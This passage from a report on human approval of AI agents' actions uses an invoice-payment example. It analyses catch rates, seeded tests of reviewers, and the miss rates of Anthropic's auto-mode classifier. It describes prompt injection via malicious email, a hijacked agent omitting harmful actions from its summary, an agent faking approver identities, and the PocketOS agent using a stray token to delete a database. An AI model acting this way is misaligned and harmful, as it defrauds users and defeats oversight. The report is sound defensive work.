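This agreement still leaves the operator with the difficult task of deciding what counts as serious. The examples give more help with that decision. The Five Eyes agencies list system resets, traffic leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. They also want a person to review requests to delete logs before they are carried out. IMDA lists edits to sensitive data, permanent deletions, outgoing messages, payments and final decisions in fields such as health care or law.

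The advice on payments is less uniform. IMDA's framework includes payments of any size in its list of irreversible actions, but elsewhere gives the example of requiring approval only above a set amount. NIST proposes transaction limits and "step-up approval", in which an agent acts alone up to a certain point and then needs further permission. A limit would save the invoice company time on small bills. It would need to cover each supplier's daily total as well as single payments, or an agent could split one large payment into several small ones, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

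The Five Eyes agencies go further than the others by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent's payments even if a person approves them. Yet the agencies also recommend approval for high-impact actions, which suggests that they expect some organisations to delegate such actions anyway. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May 2026, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended starting with lower-risk uses and requiring approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. A company that lets an agent make payments can use the advice on approval, but it cannot claim that the agencies endorse the deployment.

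The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. They also recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. These recommendations are compatible if the agent can add approval requests but cannot skip those the operator requires. An agent following a hidden instruction may show no uncertainty, so referring uncertain cases cannot replace fixed rules for approval.

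A fixed list also misses ordinary actions in odd circumstances. IMDA therefore recommends checkpoints for unusual behaviour, such as access to a database outside the agent's job or a delivery route twice as long as the median. The invoice company could ask for a second approval when a payment is three times a supplier's usual amount or the first after a change of bank details. It should calculate the usual amount from the bank's payment history, not the agent's notes, which a malicious email could have altered.

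Software outside the model has to enforce whichever rules an operator adopts. In the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam summarise, Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argue for at least one enforcement layer that follows fixed rules and does not rely on the model. IMDA gives the same advice in its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and tells operators to test the restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions. At the invoice company, a tester could tell the agent to pay a dummy supplier and check that no payment is sent before someone approves it.

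The documents above are voluntary, whereas the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), override the output and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, but for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

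The high-risk category would probably include an agent that screens job applicants but not one that pays suppliers. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another of IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and managers. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

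### When one approval is too few

The idea that some actions need two people's approval is much older than AI agents. NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) contains a control called dual authorization, AC-3(2). The organisation chooses which commands need dual authorization, and the system executes them only after two authorised people have approved them.

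In the discussion reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST describes the control as a way to reduce the risk from insiders and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. It also asks organisations to consider the danger of delay where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems* sets out starting selections of controls for different systems, and none of them includes dual authorization. An organisation must therefore choose to add it, and few auditors will ask why it is missing unless the organisation's own policy requires it.

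Companies that replace an employee with an agent may lose a second human check without noticing. In many accounts departments, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. If an agent takes over the entry and the second employee still releases the payment, the procedure still has two steps, but only one person has looked at the payment. To keep two-person control, the company has to have two people check each payment in addition to the agent.

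The Five Eyes agencies instead recommend approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and a person's approval in addition to the agents' agreement for high stakes. Adding agents costs less than adding employees, and they may catch simple mistakes such as a mismatched amount. However, they may not fail independently, since the Gray Swan competition showed that even agents built on different models can accept the same malicious text. For a change of bank details, an agent can usefully filter requests before they reach people, but it is a poor substitute for one of the two people.

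Two reviewers can also make the same mistake. If the second sees that a colleague has already approved the request, the second check may become a formality. Suppose each reviewer misses one fraud in five. If they judge independently, both miss about one in 25, but if the second always follows the first, the pair still misses one in five.

The company can make the checks more independent by giving the reviewers different jobs and hiding each one's decision from the other until both have decided. One could phone the supplier while the other compares the change with the contract and the payment history. This takes longer than two clicks on the same screen, and it is practical only because, under the table's rules, just three actions a day go to two people.

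### What the reviewer sees

Suppose the change of bank details in the earlier fraud now needs approval, and the agent sends the reviewer this message: "The packaging supplier has updated its payment details. Apply the change?" The message sounds routine and gives a busy reviewer no reason to refuse.

A better approval request would contain the following, again with illustrative details.

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
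|---|---|
| Action | Replace the bank account of the packaging supplier, record 417 |
| Old and new values | The account ending 3391, in use for six years, becomes the account ending 8820 |
| Origin | The agent had read one email from outside the company; no employee asked for this change |
| Consequences | All later payments go to the new account; $50,400 falls due within 30 days |
| Check before approval | Phone the supplier on the number in the signed contract |
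| Scope | This change, once |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today; without approval, the system refuses the change |

The scaffolding can fill in the action from the tool call, because the call contains the exact record and account number that the agent wants to send. It should translate codes into names that a person understands. At PocketOS, it would have looked up the volume's code at the hosting company and shown that the volume contained the production database.

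Reviewers also need technical commands explained in plain language. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, does this for complex shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) and includes their side effects. In IMDA's example, the agent proposes to back up a database and explains that the original will not change. That helps a reviewer who is worried about damage, but one worried about a data leak would care more that the command creates a second full copy of the data. CodeBuddy mentions the copy but does not present it as a risk. The reviewer should therefore see the command as well as the explanation, particularly if the same model wrote both.

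The origin of an instruction is harder to establish because, as IMDA warns, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. The scaffolding can instead list the outside material the model received before it made the call. That list is useless if the agent has read 200 emails in one session, but if the company starts a new session for each email, the list contains only one item, which the clerk can open. The scaffolding should also show the email's full text, including any passage that is invisible in a normal mail program.

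The approval system should get the old value, the payments due and the date of the last change directly from the register and the payment system, because a hijacked agent may leave the harmful action out of its summary. The summary can help the reviewer understand the task, but the screen should label it as the agent's statement and show it separately from the other information.

For some decisions, a reviewer needs to see a record's history as well as its current values. In the earlier fraud, the account on the payment form matched the register, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. The reviewer would have needed to see that the account was two weeks old and that nobody had confirmed it by phone.

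A request that shows everything would be unreadable, and IMDA advises operators to keep requests short instead of presenting long logs or raw data. It suggests adding information such as the action's risk or a confidence score. A risk rating from the company's own table would be useful, but a confidence score is less helpful if it comes from the agent, because a misled agent can still report high confidence. The invoice company could show the seven parts above on one screen, with the email and the full tool call one click away.

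The reviewer also needs response options that suit the request. IMDA considers approval or rejection enough for simple actions, but suggests that reviewers may do better to edit a proposed plan. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification. At the invoice company, the form for new bank details could have fields for whom the clerk phoned, the number and the time of the call. These are more useful than a box marked "I have checked this change", because a clerk who had not made the call would have to invent the answers. An edited request should go through the same checks as a new one, because the reviewer may mistype an account number.

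### Making the approval apply to one action

A sound approval can still let a harmful action through later. After a reviewer approves a payment, for example, the agent might change the amount, repeat the payment or use an old permission for a new purpose. To prevent this, the approval system can calculate a digital fingerprint of the exact tool call, including the supplier, the account and the amount, and attach it to the approval. When the call arrives, the payment system calculates the fingerprint again and refuses any call that does not match. It also marks the approval as used, so the agent cannot send the same payment twice.

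The payment system is a better place for this check than the scaffolding alone. If the invoice agent found a stray login for the payment system, as the PocketOS agent found its token, its call might bypass a check in the scaffolding. A payment system that requires a valid approval for every payment would reject an unapproved one, whichever login the agent used.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions only once, at start-up. In their example, a customer support agent still relies on stored permissions after an attacker has taken over its scheduling component. The attacker can then reach account functions that should have required a separate check for each request. The agencies recommend that agents prove their identity before every privileged call and that authorised commands carry a cryptographic signature.

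Developers nevertheless want approvals that last longer, because they save repeated clicks and because too many requests can wear down a reviewer's attention. Under CodeBuddy's default settings, as IMDA describes them, reading a file needs no approval, permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command.

A lasting permission may let through a later command that resembles the approved one but does something else. In one of IMDA's examples, a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can require new approval if its monitoring finds the new command suspicious. A rule that the executed command must exactly match the approved one would stop it without any judgement about what looks suspicious. Lasting permissions are reasonable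 for edits to a prototype that a programmer can easily restore, but poorly suited to payments.

Approvals should also expire, because the facts can change while a request waits. A colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier may have reported a fraudulent email. Even an hour is long enough for a record to change, so the payment system should also read the register again immediately before it pays. If the account or the amount due has changed, it should cancel the approval and send a new request.

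The system should refuse an action if nobody answers the request for approval. IMDA recommends denying an action when supervisors are unreachable, and also when the agent attempts something new for which the organisation has no approval policy. The second case matters because software updates can give an agent actions that were not on the original list. Refusing can cause delays, such as late payments to suppliers when the only reviewer is ill. Sending unanswered requests to a deputy is a better remedy than approving them automatically.

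In some settings, waiting can do more damage than a wrong action, such as when a plant operator may need to shut down a machine at once. NIST proposes "break-glass" mechanisms for urgent intervention, with strong approval, monitoring and auditing. The invoice company would rarely need one, since a late payment usually costs less than a payment to a criminal. It should still decide in advance who may use one, because attackers who impersonate suppliers often claim that a payment is urgent.

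Finally, each decision needs a log entry, which should contain the approval request as the reviewer saw it, the reviewer's name, the decision, the time and the call the system then executed. Without a record of what the clerk saw, a company that had paid a fraudster could not tell whether the clerk had ignored a warning or had never received one. NIST proposes linking an agent's actions to the original user request and to the approval. The Five Eyes agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs.

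### Approving an action or a whole plan

A reviewer who approves each action sees its exact details but can miss the larger pattern. A clerk who sees a changed phone number on Monday and a changed bank account on Thursday may find each reasonable, but a plan that showed both changes together would look more suspicious. Approving a plan also interrupts people less often and lets them correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts work.

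An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a person who approves its plan in advance cannot review every action it will take. In the morning, the plan might be to open the mail, match the invoices, update the register and pay what is due. A clerk who approves that plan has not reviewed the malicious email, because the agent has not opened it yet. If the approval covers all later updates to the register, it also covers the attacker's change.

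Plan approval works better when the plan fixes the details that matter and another system enforces them. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, describes such an arrangement for its payroll agent in one of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records it may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The employees' salaries and bank details stay in that hardware and never reach the agent.

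IMDA reports no independent test of this system, but the design suits payroll well because the company knows before each run whom it will pay and roughly how much. The invoice company knows less in advance, since new invoices arrive every day. A ceiling alone would give it little protection, because a fraudulent payment of $4,200 would fit under any total high enough to cover a normal day's invoices.

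The invoice company can get most of the benefit by asking for approval later in the day. The agent first reads the mail, matches the invoices and drafts all the payments. At three o'clock the clerk receives a list of them, each with its supplier, account, amount and supporting invoices. The list contains exact actions instead of intentions because the agent has already finished reading. The clerk can compare the payments, spot a duplicate and notice that two suppliers now share a bank account.

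Even when 18 payments are on one list, the clerk still needs about four minutes to check each, and should be able to reject one without rejecting the rest. The largest payment still needs a second person, and changes of bank details stay off the list because they need a phone call and two approvals of their own. The payment system then accepts only the payments the reviewers approved. If a payment fails and the agent tries another account, that counts as a new action, so the clerk receives a new request.

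## Measuring whether reviewers catch harmful actions

After the clerk at the invoice company works through the three o'clock list, the log shows that a named employee could have stopped each payment but let it go ahead. That record is useful after a fraud, but it does not show that the clerk understood the requests or would have noticed a false bank account. In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Sabri describes human approval as a common safeguard for agents and "one of the least measured".

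The approver named in a log may not even be a real person. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent created fake online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a person to approve malicious code. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, head of security at the financial technology company Infineo, argues that an agent that can create accounts could invent a convincing approver, especially in an organisation too large for everyone to know each other. He suggests requiring a fingerprint or a physical security key to prove that a person is present. A product manager at Yubico, which sells such keys, makes a similar case in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*. A key can establish who approved a payment, but it doesn't show whether that person read the request.

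To find out whether reviewers notice harm, the company needs two numbers. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that reviewers reject. The false rejection rate is the share of harmless actions that they reject by mistake. The company needs both because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but would also block every legitimate payment to suppliers.

### What a catch rate means over a year

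The invoice agent sends 20 approval requests a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. Suppose 10 of them are harmful, because of fraud or the agent's mistakes. If reviewers catch 70% of harmful requests, three will pass on average. The chance that reviewers catch all 10 is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one harmful request passes is about 97%.

| Catch rate | Harmful requests that pass, on average | Chance that at least one passes |
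|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 97% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

Even a 95% catch rate, which would be impressive for any repetitive task, leaves the company with a 40% chance each year of at least one harmful action.

The right-hand column assumes that the ten requests are independent. If all ten came from one criminal using one trick, the reviewers might catch all of them or none. With a 70% catch rate, the chance that at least one request passes in a year would then fall to 30%, but all ten would pass together. The average number of misses is three in both cases. A company that can absorb a few small losses but not one large one should worry more about a trick its reviewers never notice than about occasional lapses.

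False rejections also create work. If reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of the 4,990 harmless requests, they make about 100 mistakes a year, which take 25 hours to sort out at 15 minutes each. With a 70% catch rate, only about seven of the year's 107 rejections would be justified, or one in 15. A clerk who keeps hearing that a rejected payment was fine may become less willing to reject the next one.

The company should also measure the catch rate separately for each kind of action. Missing three false invoices of $4,200 each costs $12,600, but missing one change to a major supplier's bank details could cost much more. If reviewers are good at catching duplicate invoices but bad at catching harmful bank changes, a single overall catch rate could still look good.

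### How often people notice a harmful request

The most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on a programmer's computer and long asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the request could not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

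At that rate, eight or nine of the invoice company's ten harmful requests would pass. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests, is a plausible explanation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who click through requests quickly would be more likely to reach their fiftieth, and Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when each command appeared.

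The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own software. But the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a fraudulent invoice is designed to look normal. The invoice clerk also spends four minutes on each of 20 requests instead of dismissing a prompt to get back to work. The experiment did not measure the catch rate of slow, deliberate review.

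Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's August 2026 announcement gives 97%. A high approval rate cannot distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, since even a perfect reviewer at the invoice company would approve 4,990 of 5,000 requests, or 99.8%. Anthropic nevertheless takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they read some requests. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, since a user may reject a safe plan for building the wrong thing.

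Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

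An earlier Anthropic study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users give agents more of this freedom as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, new users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, while users with 750 sessions behind them ran more than 40% that way. Anthropic interprets the increase as a gradual build-up of trust, along with users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Hundreds of uneventful sessions are a reasonable basis for trusting an agent with routine work, but they are little evidence of how it would respond to an attack the user has never encountered.

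People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. At the invoice company, 0.2% of requests are harmful. Finding a tool in an image is different from judging a payment, so these percentages don't apply directly to reviewers, but the experiment is a reason to expect lower catch rates when harm is rare.

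People also rely too heavily on automated aids. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an aid that was usually right. These participants missed events the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at the monitoring task. A green "matches purchase order" label on the invoice company's approval screen could have the same effect. The label would be correct in the bank fraud described earlier, and the clerk might not check anything else.

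Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the products are largely at fault. They write that developers tell users to check for mistakes but provide almost none of the mechanisms needed to check effectively. Their position paper contains no new measurement of reviewers, but its central claim fits the coding experiment, in which a person was in the loop for every dangerous command and most of those commands got through.

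### Testing reviewers with seeded requests

An operator can measure its own catch rate by placing harmful test requests in the normal queue. The invoice company could use the following procedure.

1. Someone outside the accounts team writes the tests from the company's list of threats. They might include a changed bank account, a duplicate invoice, a supplier's name with one letter altered, and a large payment split in two to avoid the $100,000 limit.
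2. The payment system marks each test in a field that reviewers cannot see, and refuses to execute it whatever they decide.
3. The tests appear at irregular times, including at the end of a long list and late on a Friday.
4. The company decides beforehand what counts as a catch. Rejecting the request or referring it to a colleague counts, but raising a doubt after approving it does not.
5. The reviewer learns the result shortly after deciding.

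Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. A clerk who does the job properly may phone a real supplier about a bank account invented for a test, so the company should arrange such tests with a few suppliers in advance.

Some tests should start with a malicious email instead of a finished request, so that they check the software as well as the clerk. A conference programme from OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, includes a talk on reviewing approval screens as part of an application's security. If the clerk misses a test because the screen cut off the account number, the company should fix the screen. Tests that start with an email produce fewer usable results, because the agent will often ignore the email and never send a request.

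The number of tests a company needs depends on how low a miss rate it wants to claim. If reviewers miss a share *p* of harmful requests, the chance that they catch all *n* harmful requests in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do catch them all, the company can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, any value of *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

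| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

To support a claim that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of harmful requests, the company needs 300 tests without a miss. With one miss in 300, it can only claim that they miss fewer than about 1.6%. The result applies only to the kinds of harm in the tests and to reviewers working under similar conditions.

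A small company will struggle to run that many tests. They would take six years at one a week or about 14 months at one a day, but daily tests would raise the share of harmful requests in the queue from 0.2% to about 5%. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so daily tests would probably overstate how well the clerk catches real fraud. Combining results from several clerks is quicker, but the average may hide a clerk who misses half the harmful requests.

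Poor performance shows up much sooner. A reviewer with a 70% catch rate has only a 3% chance of passing ten tests in a row. If reviewers miss six of 20 tests, their true catch rate probably lies between 48% and 85%. That range is too wide for a precise report to the board, but it is enough to show that the company should change something. The company could start with one or two tests a week, mainly on changes of bank details.

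The company can estimate the false rejection rate from ordinary work by checking which refused requests turned out to be legitimate. Recording decision times is also useful because they can reveal missing checks. For example, a clerk who approves a change to bank details in eight seconds has not phoned anyone to confirm it. A longer decision time does not prove that a check took place, since a clerk who takes four minutes may have spent three of them on something else.

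A simpler measure in use is how often a person agrees with the AI. In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Randall Degges of the software security company Snyk proposes logging an AI system's decisions, having a person judge whether they would have decided the same way, and calculating a score. He says engineers become comfortable removing the person as the score approaches 100%. This measure works for frequent errors but badly for rare ones. Software that approved all 5,000 of the invoice agent's requests would miss all ten harmful ones and still agree with a perfect reviewer 99.8% of the time.

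### Having software review the requests

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands through auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which software allows or blocks each command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026.

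In auto mode, fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing files within the project. A classifier, which is an AI model, then allows or blocks each remaining action based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds the documents the agent has read, so that hidden instructions in them cannot reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans those documents and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

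The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. Because the second check runs only on flagged actions, it can release actions but not block additional ones. It therefore reduces false alarms and increases misses, as Anthropic's early tests showed.

| Measure | First check only | Both checks |
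|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 from real use | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data thefts missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic but also the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

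If these rates held for invoices, which nobody has tested, the full system would wrongly block about 20 of the 4,990 harmless requests a year and miss one or two of the ten harmful ones. The first check alone would wrongly block about 424 harmless requests but miss fewer than one harmful request a year on average. Anthropic needs fewer interruptions because it designed auto mode for people who want to leave an agent running. The invoice company has a clerk available, so it could use the cautious first check to decide which requests get a closer look, which would add fewer than two false alarms a day.

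Anthropic acknowledges that, without the documents, the classifier cannot always tell whether the agent found a detail in a legitimate source or invented it. This would be a serious limitation in accounts work. At the invoice company, a classifier of this design might notice that no employee had asked for a change of bank details, but it could not tell whether an account number belonged to the supplier, which the clerk can find out by phone.

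Error rates also vary with the test. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a test of 128 scenarios where the user's permission was ambiguous. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because the agent made risky changes by editing project files, which the classifier does not check. The test concentrated on ambiguous cases, so 81% is not a general miss rate, and neither is 7%.

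In another test, Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tried 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and all 720 attempts against each model failed. This is weak evidence that the permission checks work, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checks at all. The models themselves had already resisted nearly everything. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the highest plausible success rate at about 0.4%, but if repeats of the same scenario mostly give the same result, 72 is the better count and the limit is about 4%.

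Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own settings and may give the agent different work in each, and because an AI model graded the harm.

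Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have helped very little in the experiment. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6% instead of 89%. This assumes that either one can block an action. If the person could overrule the classifier, the two together might do worse than the classifier alone.

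Wider research on people working with AI points to the same risk. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

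For the invoice company, this suggests dividing the work by who has the better information. Software can compare every amount, date and account number with the same accuracy throughout. The clerk can phone the supplier and knows that the packaging firm has just moved offices. Either should be able to stop a payment, and overruling the software should require a second person.

### The argument for moving beyond human approval

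The value of a human in the loop was in dispute at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2026. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) gives scale as a reason to move beyond this kind of oversight, because companies will soon deploy agents by the thousand. A thousand agents like the one at the invoice company would send 20,000 requests a day. At four minutes each, reviewing them would occupy about 167 people full-time. Few companies would hire that many, so each reviewer would have to work faster or approve requests without looking at them.

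Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, had made a related argument at another conference, RSAC, in March. According to IT Brew, she said that security teams rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour and most on technical ones they can prove over time. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud added that people are too slow to respond to an attack carried out by agents. His point is about defending against attacks in progress, where minutes matter, and hardly applies to a supplier's payment that can wait until five o'clock.

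According to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity told the conference that controls often check each step separately and miss the danger in the sequence. In his example, the deletion of the PocketOS database, the agent gained power as it went along, but he thought the system should have trusted it less with each unexpected step. Adding reviewers would not solve this problem if each saw only one command. Requiring a new approval when an agent uses a credential it has not needed before could help.

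Others at the conference defended a more limited form of human approval. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders wanted human oversight for high-risk actions. The analyst Jon Oltsik told SiliconANGLE, whose video programme was a paid media partner of the event, that organisations have to choose more carefully where to involve a person. Both positions are compatible with the argument about scale, because both accept that people should review less.

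Giving reviewers fewer requests would probably help. An article by the training organisation SANS describes a person who clicks through 50 decisions a minute as decoration, and recommends reserving approval for decisions that need human authority. The drop from 17% to 5% in the coding experiment fits this advice, but even 17% is poor, so cutting the number of requests is not enough on its own. No published test measures how much clearer requests and independent checks would raise the catch rate for agents' payments, so the invoice company has good reason to run its own test.

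Garcia, the security chief at Infineo, faces the same pressure in software development. His agents produce dozens of code changes a day, perhaps 99% of which are fine, and he expects that tired reviewers will approve the one that isn't. He considers this a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than agents that manipulate reviewers. His team is building agents that inspect other agents' work and select what a person should examine, sometimes with suggested questions. He gives no error rates for them. Operators should also test such a filter with seeded requests before relying on it, because reviewers cannot catch a harmful action that the filter doesn't pass on to them.

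Anthropic still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Given the 13.6% catch rate, this recommendation makes sense only if people review those few changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed routine commands.

### Does approval make anyone accountable?

Some defenders of human approval would keep it even if software caught more harm. They argue that an organisation needs a person who answers for its actions. A company cannot discipline a classifier or have it explain a missed payment to a supplier. In some cases the law or a contract requires an accountable person, and Garcia notes that he has to sign off audits personally. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, told Black Hat that people need confidence that they are "the supported and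 accountable entity", as quoted by SC Media.

Accountability may also make people more careful. In a later flight simulation experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of automation bias than the others. They could also check other instruments when the automated aid was wrong. Telling a clerk to take responsibility is unlikely to help if the approval screen shows only the agent's summary.

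*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how this kind of accountability can go wrong. Elish compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, that person takes the blame, even with little control over what happened, while the technology and the organisation behind it avoid blame. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation at short notice. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped their task.

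An approval step can produce the same outcome. After a payment to a criminal, the invoice company could point to the clerk's name in the log, even if the clerk had only eight seconds to decide and only the agent's summary to read. But if most people in the clerk's position would have approved the same request, the company can learn very little from the name about where the failure lay.

Elish's argument counts against blaming people who had no real chance to prevent the harm, but it is compatible with holding other reviewers responsible for their approvals. A clerk who had the supplier's number, ten minutes and clear instructions to call, but invented the answers on the form, has failed in a duty they could have carried out. To distinguish these cases, a company can check how much time the reviewer had, what the screen showed, whether the reviewer could refuse, and how often reviewers catch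 similar requests in tests.

A company can easily give reviewers the power to refuse on paper and then discourage them from using it. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that a named person needs the authority to stop an action without being penalised for it. At a 2% false rejection rate, the invoice clerk will wrongly delay about 100 payments a year, and suppliers will complain about some of them. If the clerk's manager holds each complaint against the clerk, approving payments is the safest choice for the clerk's career.

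Seeded tests can also show when responsibility belongs with managers. If clerks miss three in ten harmful requests in the company's tests, and a manager leaves the workload and approval screen unchanged, that manager has accepted the expected losses on the company's behalf. The company could record this decision as carefully as it records payments, including the measured catch rate, the manager's name and the date of the next test.

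## Limiting and stopping an agent when review fails

If reviewers catch 70% of harmful requests, about three of the ten that the invoice company expects in a year will get through. The damage from those three depends on what the agent's access allows it to do and how soon somebody stops it. An operator can determine much of this in advance with controls that work even when the clerk isn't paying attention.

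In NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue for such controls. They compare approval fatigue to the effect of an attack in which criminals send an employee repeated login prompts until the employee accepts one.

### An identity for each agent

People often set up an agent by giving it their own login. If the invoice agent used the clerk's login, the supplier register would record the agent's changes under the clerk's name. After a fraud, nobody could tell from the register whether the clerk or the agent had replaced the bank account. The company also couldn't lock the agent out without locking out the clerk.

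Giving the agent its own credentials, known as agent identity, solves both problems. Typically, the agent proves its identity to an authorisation server, which issues a token, a piece of data that the agent presents with each request. The token can specify the agent, the employee who started the task, the system the agent may use and when the token expires. NIST recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for a user without the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives programs identities that other systems can verify.

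Agents on an employee's computer are harder to limit because they commonly run under the employee's account and can open whatever the employee can. NIST suggests confining them to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can run commands but reach little outside it.

A separate identity does not make an agent's actions correct. In the bank details fraud, the register would accurately show that the invoice agent had made the change, and the money would still go to the attacker. In joint guidance published in May 2026, six national cyber agencies describe a similar case, in which an attacker misuses an agent with too much access and the resulting logs "appear legitimate and delay detection" (quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*).

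### The ten tenets and the control overlays

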